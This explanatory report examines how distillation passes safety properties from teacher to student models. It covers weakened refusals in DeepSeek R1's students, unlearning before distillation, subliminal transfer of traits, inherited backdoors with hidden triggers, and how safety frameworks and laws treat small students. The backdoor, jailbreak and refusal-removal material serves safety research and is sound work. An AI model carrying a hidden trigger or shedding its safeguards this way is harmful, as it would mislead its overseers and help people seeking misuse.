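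Comparing the students with their teacher is harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania attacked R1 with 50 harmful prompts and succeeded every time. That test used different questions and methods, so its result can't be compared with the refusal rates above, but it suggests that R1 had weak safeguards to pass on. The students also did not receive some of R1's safety training, because DeepSeek-AI used 12,000 questions about harmful requests in R1's reinforcement learning and the students had no reinforcement learning.

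*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a larger loss, with a distilled R1 model doing worse than the original model on every safety test. Different languages and attacks may account for some of the disagreement with the Chinese results. The outcome also depends on how the developer distils. *aiXamine* (2026) found that distillation from R1 sharply reduced Qwen2.5-14B's robustness to inputs altered to mislead the model, while the distillation method behind the Cogito models improved it. That comparison did not cover refusals.

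Developers can repair much of the damage with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems, and reported an 18% increase in refusals with no significant decline in reasoning. Fine-tuning can remove refusals just as easily, so on a public model this training protects ordinary users much more than it hinders someone determined to misuse the model.

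### Why reasoning traces can weaken refusals

DeepSeek-AI's training set is mostly mathematics and code, where the right response is almost always to do the task. A student trained on hundreds of thousands of such examples is shown few refusals.

Adding safe examples from the same teacher doesn't necessarily fix this. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned R1's students on safe responses that R1 had written, and the students still produced harmful answers. The researchers traced the problem to five risky patterns in R1's reasoning, such as showing no awareness that a request was dangerous or wavering about whether to comply. Removing every example with any of these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data.

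Training on traces that end in a refusal may not make the student safe, because the student learns to predict every token of the trace as well as the answer. If R1 uses 500 tokens to work out how to fulfil a request and then refuses in 30, about 94% of the training tokens come from the reasoning. The student may learn to reproduce that reasoning well but end with something other than a refusal. A trace can also contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces.

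The first sentence of a student's reasoning seems to matter most to whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that for some prompts, refusal by R1's 8B Llama student depends on this sentence, and that the 7B Qwen student followed the same pattern. DeepSeek-AI's sample traces for a poem and a programming task both open by accepting the task, in one case with "Okay, I need to help the user". A student that has learned to begin this way may be set on complying before its reasoning addresses whether the request is harmful. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, the decision to refuse developed more gradually over the trace.

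### Suppressing an ability before distillation

A developer might want to distil everything except the dangerous abilities. One approach, called unlearning, is to suppress those abilities in the teacher first. Ordinary unlearning changes a model's outputs but leaves the ability largely intact in its weights, so a few steps of fine-tuning can restore it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a new student trained on the suppressed model's outputs does not regain the ability as easily.

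Their first experiment used Korean as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They gave the same training to a student with random initial weights. When they fine-tuned the models on Korean, the copy of the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student took about as long as the English-only model. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights.

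In practice, a developer has no teacher that never learned the ability. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a new student. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text. A student that copies those probabilities learns almost nothing about Korean, even if the teacher's weights still contain knowledge of it. The new students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as the English-only model.

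The quality of the suppression also affected how well the student resisted relearning. In a parallel experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from teacher models while keeping addition and subtraction. The best teacher still solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. Another teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

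Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It starts the student from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage made relearning harder but required more training to repair.

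The alternative to UNDO is to filter the dangerous material out of the training data and retrain the model. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO also required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. A real filter would miss some dangerous documents, so the comparison favours filtering in this respect.

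The results on real hazards are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B and used WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons or cyberattacks. UNDO made that knowledge harder to restore under seven kinds of relearning attack. But the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar balance between safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only about 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as much text as Google used in pre-training.

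A developer who already plans to distil a withheld flagship could, with little extra work, first unlearn the dangerous ability in a copy of the teacher. This would suit students trained from scratch, such as Gemma 3, but not students like R1's, which started from other companies' pre-trained models and may have learned hazardous material there. Lee and colleagues trained only on the teacher's probabilities, so their students could be trained on Korean text without learning to predict it. A mixed loss like Llama 4's also trains the student on the actual next token, which would teach it what the teacher had suppressed unless the developer filtered the text as well. At best, the method makes an ability only as hard to add as it would be in a model that had never learned it.

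### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering and unlearning both depend on a developer knowing which data give a model an ability. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where a developer can't tell, which they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal, fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and found that the student preferred the same animal.

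The effect was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's preference change its weights by a small amount $\delta$. Write $J$ for the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights on some piece of text. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, and its probabilities by about $HJ\delta$, where $H$ converts small changes in logits into changes in probabilities. One training step of size $\eta$ on the teacher's probabilities changes the student's weights by

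$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}(P_T - P_S) \approx \eta\,J^{\top}HJ\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta \approx \eta\,(J\delta)^{\top}H(J\delta) \ge 0.$$

The last quantity can't be negative, because $H$ is a covariance matrix. To this approximation, a training step on any text, including lists of numbers, either moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or doesn't move it along that direction at all. The same holds on average for text sampled from the teacher. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different, and there is no general reason for its steps to point along $\delta$.

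Most experiments with number sequences fit this account. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million sequences. After being trained on these sequences, a student from the same Qwen model named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model family. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than transfer within the same model.

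Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much shared initial weights and shared training data each matter. They used families of small models whose developers had varied the two separately. For each teacher-student pair, they counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference.

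| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results were statistically significant, so the effect can occur when teacher and student don't share a starting model, but it is usually small. Some of the largest gains between different models came only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

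Tang and colleagues trained students on soft targets, the teacher's next-token probabilities, computed on the student's own text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in matched comparisons a shared starting model gave no consistent advantage. Much of this preference was probably visible in the targets, since the teacher's probabilities still included "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160M model to the 410M one. A developer who filters only the training text would miss a preference passed on this way.

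Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a far smaller model. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and it is unclear how far it applies to more dangerous traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often picks up both the teacher's trait and related ones.

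### Students trained from scratch

The strongest form of subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to share a starting model. This rules it out for models pre-trained from scratch, such as Gemma 3, because they begin with random weights. A student smaller than its teacher also can't have the same set of weights. R1's students are relatively safe from this form too, because they started from Qwen and Llama models, while R1 started from a DeepSeek model.

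The protection may weaken as training goes on. Tang and colleagues took students from different points in pre-training and had teachers score their text. Students that had completed 2,000 of 143,000 steps acquired almost no preference, even from teachers with strong preferences. By 4,000 steps, less than 3% of the way through, they could acquire one. A student distilled throughout pre-training would therefore be able to acquire a preference for nearly all of that time. These were short experiments on models with 160 million parameters, so they don't show how much a Gemma-sized student would acquire over trillions of tokens.

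Some students share their teacher's weights, as the quantized versions of Gemma 3 do. A developer could also make a student by cutting layers out of a withheld flagship and then distilling the flagship into what remains. The student would start with some of the teacher's weights, so this method would be a poor choice if the developer suspected the teacher had unwanted traits. UNDO has a similar weakness when $\alpha$ is low, because the student keeps much of the suppressed model.

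### Which backdoors a student inherits

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a certain way when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone might plant one by tampering with the teacher's training data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to backdoors in distillation. They trained teachers with 3 or 4 billion parameters to refuse any request containing the letters "tq", then distilled them into students of the same model family with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. The students learned from the teachers' answers and probabilities on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

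The researchers measured selectivity, the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average rate with six other letter pairs, because a student that refuses whenever it sees any odd pair of letters hasn't inherited the teacher's rule. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for normal prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones.

| Family and position of trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
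|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random position | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger always came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. They had learned it from the 150 examples, so testing only the distilled student would have wrongly suggested that the backdoor came from the teacher. When the trigger appeared at random positions, the teacher made a large difference for Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed its teacher to learn even the easier version, with the trigger at the end. The teacher's text alone was enough for most of that learning, as a Qwen student trained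 on the teacher's answers without its probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.40.

The trigger positions that activate a student's backdoor can also differ from those that activate its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a request also refused 44% to 89% of requests with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those requests, but still refused at least 85% of requests with the trigger at the end. Someone who tested only the middle position would have concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

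When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, the students learned no selective response to it in any family. A developer whose training prompts don't contain the trigger is therefore fairly safe from a simple backdoor with a rare trigger, even if the teacher has one. But De Muri and colleagues, whom Sumit and colleagues cite, built triggers from several common tokens, and the backdoor passed to the student even though the complete trigger never appeared in the training data.

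The experiments used one trigger, one harmless response and models of at most 4 billion parameters. Still, they show that a proper check has to give the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, to the teacher, the student and a second student trained on the same data without the teacher. Outsiders can run this check on R1's students but not on Behemoth's.

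## How safety frameworks and laws treat a distilled model

Testing every small release as thoroughly as a flagship would be expensive, so Google relies on a heuristic, stated in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, that "thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ...". Google therefore ran a short set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved in-depth tests of dangerous abilities for models that might present a heightened risk. As an exception, it tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons-related hazards, because the model had become better at science and mathematics.

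### When tests of the teacher are enough

Write $C_i(M)$ for the most that someone with the weights of model $M$ could get from it on a dangerous ability $i$, using fine-tuning and as many attempts as they like. Let $L_i$ be the level of that ability at which the developer would consider publication too risky. With $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student, the heuristic is sound if

$$C_i(S) \le C_i(T) < L_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

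The left-hand inequality usually holds. Gemma 3 27B scored below Gemini 2.0 Pro on all ten tests that Google reported for both. But the condition covers every dangerous ability, and a student can beat its teacher on a narrow one, as Magistral Small did on MATH-500. A student is more likely to do so if the developer trains it only on the teacher's best answers. Users of a downloaded student can also make unlimited attempts. DeepSeek-AI's 7B student beat R1's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 by taking a majority vote over 64 attempts. A teacher's score with one attempt per question is therefore not an upper limit on what people can do with the student.

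The right-hand inequality is harder to establish because the developer has to test the teacher without its safeguards. Suppose a teacher could answer 80% of a set of hazardous questions but refuses 95% of the time, so it scores 4% and appears safe. Its student could answer only 50% of the questions, but somebody downloads it and removes the refusals by fine-tuning. The student then scores 50%, more than twelve times the teacher's score. A developer can avoid underestimating the teacher by switching off its filters and fine-tuning a copy to comply before testing it. Outsiders can't check whether the developer did this unless it describes the test.

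The heuristic also gives no assurance when the teacher fails. If $C_i(T)$ is above $L_i$, the student could be above or below $L_i$. A developer that withholds a flagship because it is dangerous is in this position, so it has to test the student directly. The teacher's results still show which abilities most need testing.

Sometimes the teacher is unfinished when the distilled model is released. Meta published Maverick while its teacher, Behemoth, was still training, so any tests of Behemoth before that release must have used an intermediate version.

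### Company frameworks

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, Google is supposed to guard its weights more closely and add safeguards to any service that uses it. Neither measure offers much protection once a model's weights are public, so the important decision about an open model comes before release. The levels depend on what a model can do, so a small model distilled from a dangerous flagship would be treated the same as an unrelated one with the same abilities.

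Google considered its shorter tests of Gemma 3 consistent with this framework. In the same passage, it acknowledged that publishing weights is irreversible and therefore needs rigorous risk assessment. If its unpublished evaluations of Gemma 4 tested for dangerous abilities, Google no longer had to rely on the heuristic for that model.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would release a model with moderate risk, hold back one with high risk and stop developing one with critical risk. The critical level applied if the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, which requires a comparison with what people can already do. Attackers can't use a withheld teacher, so a student that makes one of the teacher's dangerous abilities public for the first time should count as adding something new.

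Meta has since replaced this framework. It used the heuristic when it released Muse Glimmer in 2026, basing two of the student's risk ratings on those of Muse Spark. That inference is reasonable if Muse Spark's ratings describe what it could do without safeguards, but not if they depended on Meta's control over its own servers, because people can run Muse Glimmer on their own computers.

### New York's deleted distillation clause

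Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to models above a certain size. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills in the EU, New York, California and Michigan that base their requirements on a model's development cost or the computation used to train it. A distilled student can be small by these measures even if its teacher is very large.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered distilled models explicitly. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by knowledge distillation from such a model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

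Developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models would have needed a written safety protocol for these students. They would have been barred from deploying a student that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The protocol would also have had to cover whether someone could use a frontier model to create another one in a way that increased this risk. Because distilled students counted as frontier models, developers would have had to consider what a student could learn from the teacher.

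The clause defined distillation as a supervised technique that gives the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities", which left room for dispute. Gemma 3 27B nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Pro in competition mathematics but had less than a quarter of its score on SimpleQA, so lawyers could have argued either way about whether a student like that met the definition. They could also have argued about whether on-policy distillation counted as supervised, since some versions more closely resemble reinforcement learning.

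The $5 million minimum might have excluded even fairly large students. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training Gemma 3 27B took

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (14 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is about 1.3 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. Google used its own chips, but the act priced computation at average cloud rates. At $2 an hour the run would have cost about $2.5 million, and at $4 an hour about $5.1 million. These figures leave out the cost of running the teacher, and it was unclear whether the act would have counted that.

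In March 2026, Hochul signed an amended act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment dropped the distillation clause and the $100 million cost threshold. The amendment also dropped the ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

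A student that starts from fresh weights now counts only if its own training exceeds $10^{26}$ operations, about 44 times the estimated training compute of Gemma 3 27B. A student made by cutting layers out of the teacher is arguably a modification of the teacher, in which case the teacher's training would also count toward the threshold.

### California's law and internal use of the teacher

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and also counts later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York copied this definition almost word for word, so neither law has a distillation clause. California's legislators foresaw that smaller models might become a problem. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model and recommends that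 future safety laws not rely on computing power alone.

Both laws regulate the teacher even if its developer never releases it. Under the New York act, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California has a matching requirement. Training a student on a withheld flagship's outputs is an internal use, so a regulator could learn about it from these disclosures.

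The New York act's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out harm done by the student. It covers only incidents in which a frontier model itself gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control. A small public student that gave the same help would not be a frontier model, even though it had learned how from one. The act also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised transfer, but has no similar requirement for the outputs they use to train public models.

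### How the European Commission counts a teacher's compute

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts towards the total. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

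Under the guidelines, developers must count the computation used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, but not the computation used to train the "parent model(s) used in distillation". This includes data the developer rejects, so if the teacher writes 100 solutions and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If the student starts from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights also counts.

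Suppose a developer trains a student the size of Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The teacher is over both the EU and US state thresholds. The student's own training took about a quarter of the EU threshold and 2% of the state one. Running the teacher takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The last row of the table assumes that the teacher generates 43 billion tokens and the developer selects 4.3 billion of them, about as much as DeepSeek-AI used for R1's students.

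| How the student learns from the teacher | Computation for the teacher's outputs | Probable EU total for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the finished teacher, on all 14 trillion tokens | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{25}$, above the threshold |
| Probabilities collected while the teacher trains | Part of the teacher's own training | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$, below |
| Unpublished text written by the teacher | $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, below |

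The first row depends on a reading of the guidelines that the Commission hasn't confirmed. The guidelines don't mention soft targets, and a teacher's probabilities on existing web pages aren't obviously synthetic data. But the general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, and the exemption covers only the teacher's training. On this reading, a student could be presumed to have systemic risk if the developer ran the finished teacher, but not if the developer had collected the same kind of targets through codistillation, a difference that would have little to do with how dangerous the student was.

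The exemption for public data also has the odd effect of letting a developer lower a student's total by publishing the text that the teacher wrote for it, although other people could then train on that text.

DLA Piper advises in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a company must count the computation used to create the original model towards the total for a distilled or quantized version. That is right for a quantized model, which keeps the original's weights, but it seems to conflict with the exemption for distillation. One argument for DLA Piper's reading is that the guidelines treat any further development by the same company after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and name distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. A regulator could therefore try to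 treat a student as a later stage of its teacher. This would be hard to justify for Gemma 3, which had a large pre-training run of its own. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A developer whose model passes the threshold can contest the classification by arguing that the model is far from the most advanced, which should be easy for many students, but not by arguing that its safeguards make it safe enough. The Commission thus judges the model's abilities without relying on safeguards, as the testing heuristic requires. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An unusually strong student could meet that standard, but most would not because they trail the best flagships.

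The rules are lighter still when a company distils its model into another company's weights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company has a model developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even if the developers of the Qwen and Llama models had trained them on only a trillion tokens, each pass through DeepSeek-AI's fine-tuning data would have added about 0.4% to that compute.

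### What EU documents reveal about a teacher

Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation of the training process for the EU's AI Office, and this could include the teacher's identity. But models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they have systemic risk. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so it may well be exempt. If so, the AI Office would have no right under this rule to see that documentation.

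Open-source developers still have to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template covers AI-generated data, including data made for distillation. The summary could therefore reveal a teacher that generated text for the student, but perhaps not one that only supplied probabilities. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply. This extension doesn't apply to newer models such as Gemma 4, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

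The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the act, contains a stricter version of Google's heuristic. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already had a full risk assessment. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or raise materially different risks. It also must not differ from the reference model in design, abilities or safeguards in a way that increases risk.

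The last condition covers the case that Google's wording misses. If the teacher was acceptable partly because its developer could filter requests, a student published without those filters has different safeguards, so the developer would need to assess it more fully. However, this chapter of the code applies only to models with systemic risk, so most small students fall outside it.

### Whether withholding the teacher still helps

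If neither frameworks nor laws restrict what a student learns from its teacher, much of the protection has to come from withholding the teacher's weights. The best argument that this works is that the student is usually weaker than the teacher, especially at recalling facts and at long tasks. Further training can improve the student, but people would have to supply the missing knowledge, and a small model may not have room for it.

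Withholding the flagship's weights also stops other people from fine-tuning away its refusals, retraining it on hazardous material or using its output probabilities to train new students. They can do all of this with the published student, but any model they distil from it starts from the student's level of capability.

Withholding a flagship also gives defenders time to prepare. If small open models take several months to a year to catch up, defenders can use that period to fix software that the flagship can break into, or to improve screening of orders for dangerous biological material. This helps only if the developer tells them what the flagship can do and they act on it. Releasing a student that already has the relevant ability shortens or removes that period.

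The main counterargument is that rivals publish comparable models anyway, as Google argued for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives evidence that this was still true in June 2026. In LMArena's ranking, seven open-weight entries, each with at least 744 billion parameters, placed above Gemma 4 31B. The highest of them was 33 points behind the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies that voters would prefer the open model's answer about 45% of the time.

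Those votes mostly measure how good an answer looks to an ordinary user, and they may hide a large gap in a dangerous ability. The argument is strong only if a rival's open model has the same ability that led the developer to withhold its flagship, so it is weakest when the flagship leads the field in that ability. If every developer relies on the argument, each release may add little to what is already public while all of them together add a great deal. New York's amended act partly rules out this kind of reasoning. It excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, but only if a source "other than a foundation model" provides it. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

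A developer may also withhold the teacher's weights but sell its answers, which outsiders can use to train their own students. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee. If Anthropic's figure is right, it is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek-AI used to train R1's students. The accusations don't establish how much of Claude's ability reached other models. Many exchanges may have been short, and a company can hide its model's full reasoning traces from customers.

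Selling the teacher's answers weakens the case for keeping a student private because outsiders could learn some of the same things directly from the teacher, though they would have to pay for the answers, avoid detection and work without the teacher's probabilities. If the developer neither publishes nor sells the flagship, and no rival has published anything comparable, the released student may be the only way for outsiders to get any of the flagship's abilities. A safety test of the student is most valuable in that case, but none of these laws requires one if the student stays below the compute thresholds and the Commission doesn't designate it.
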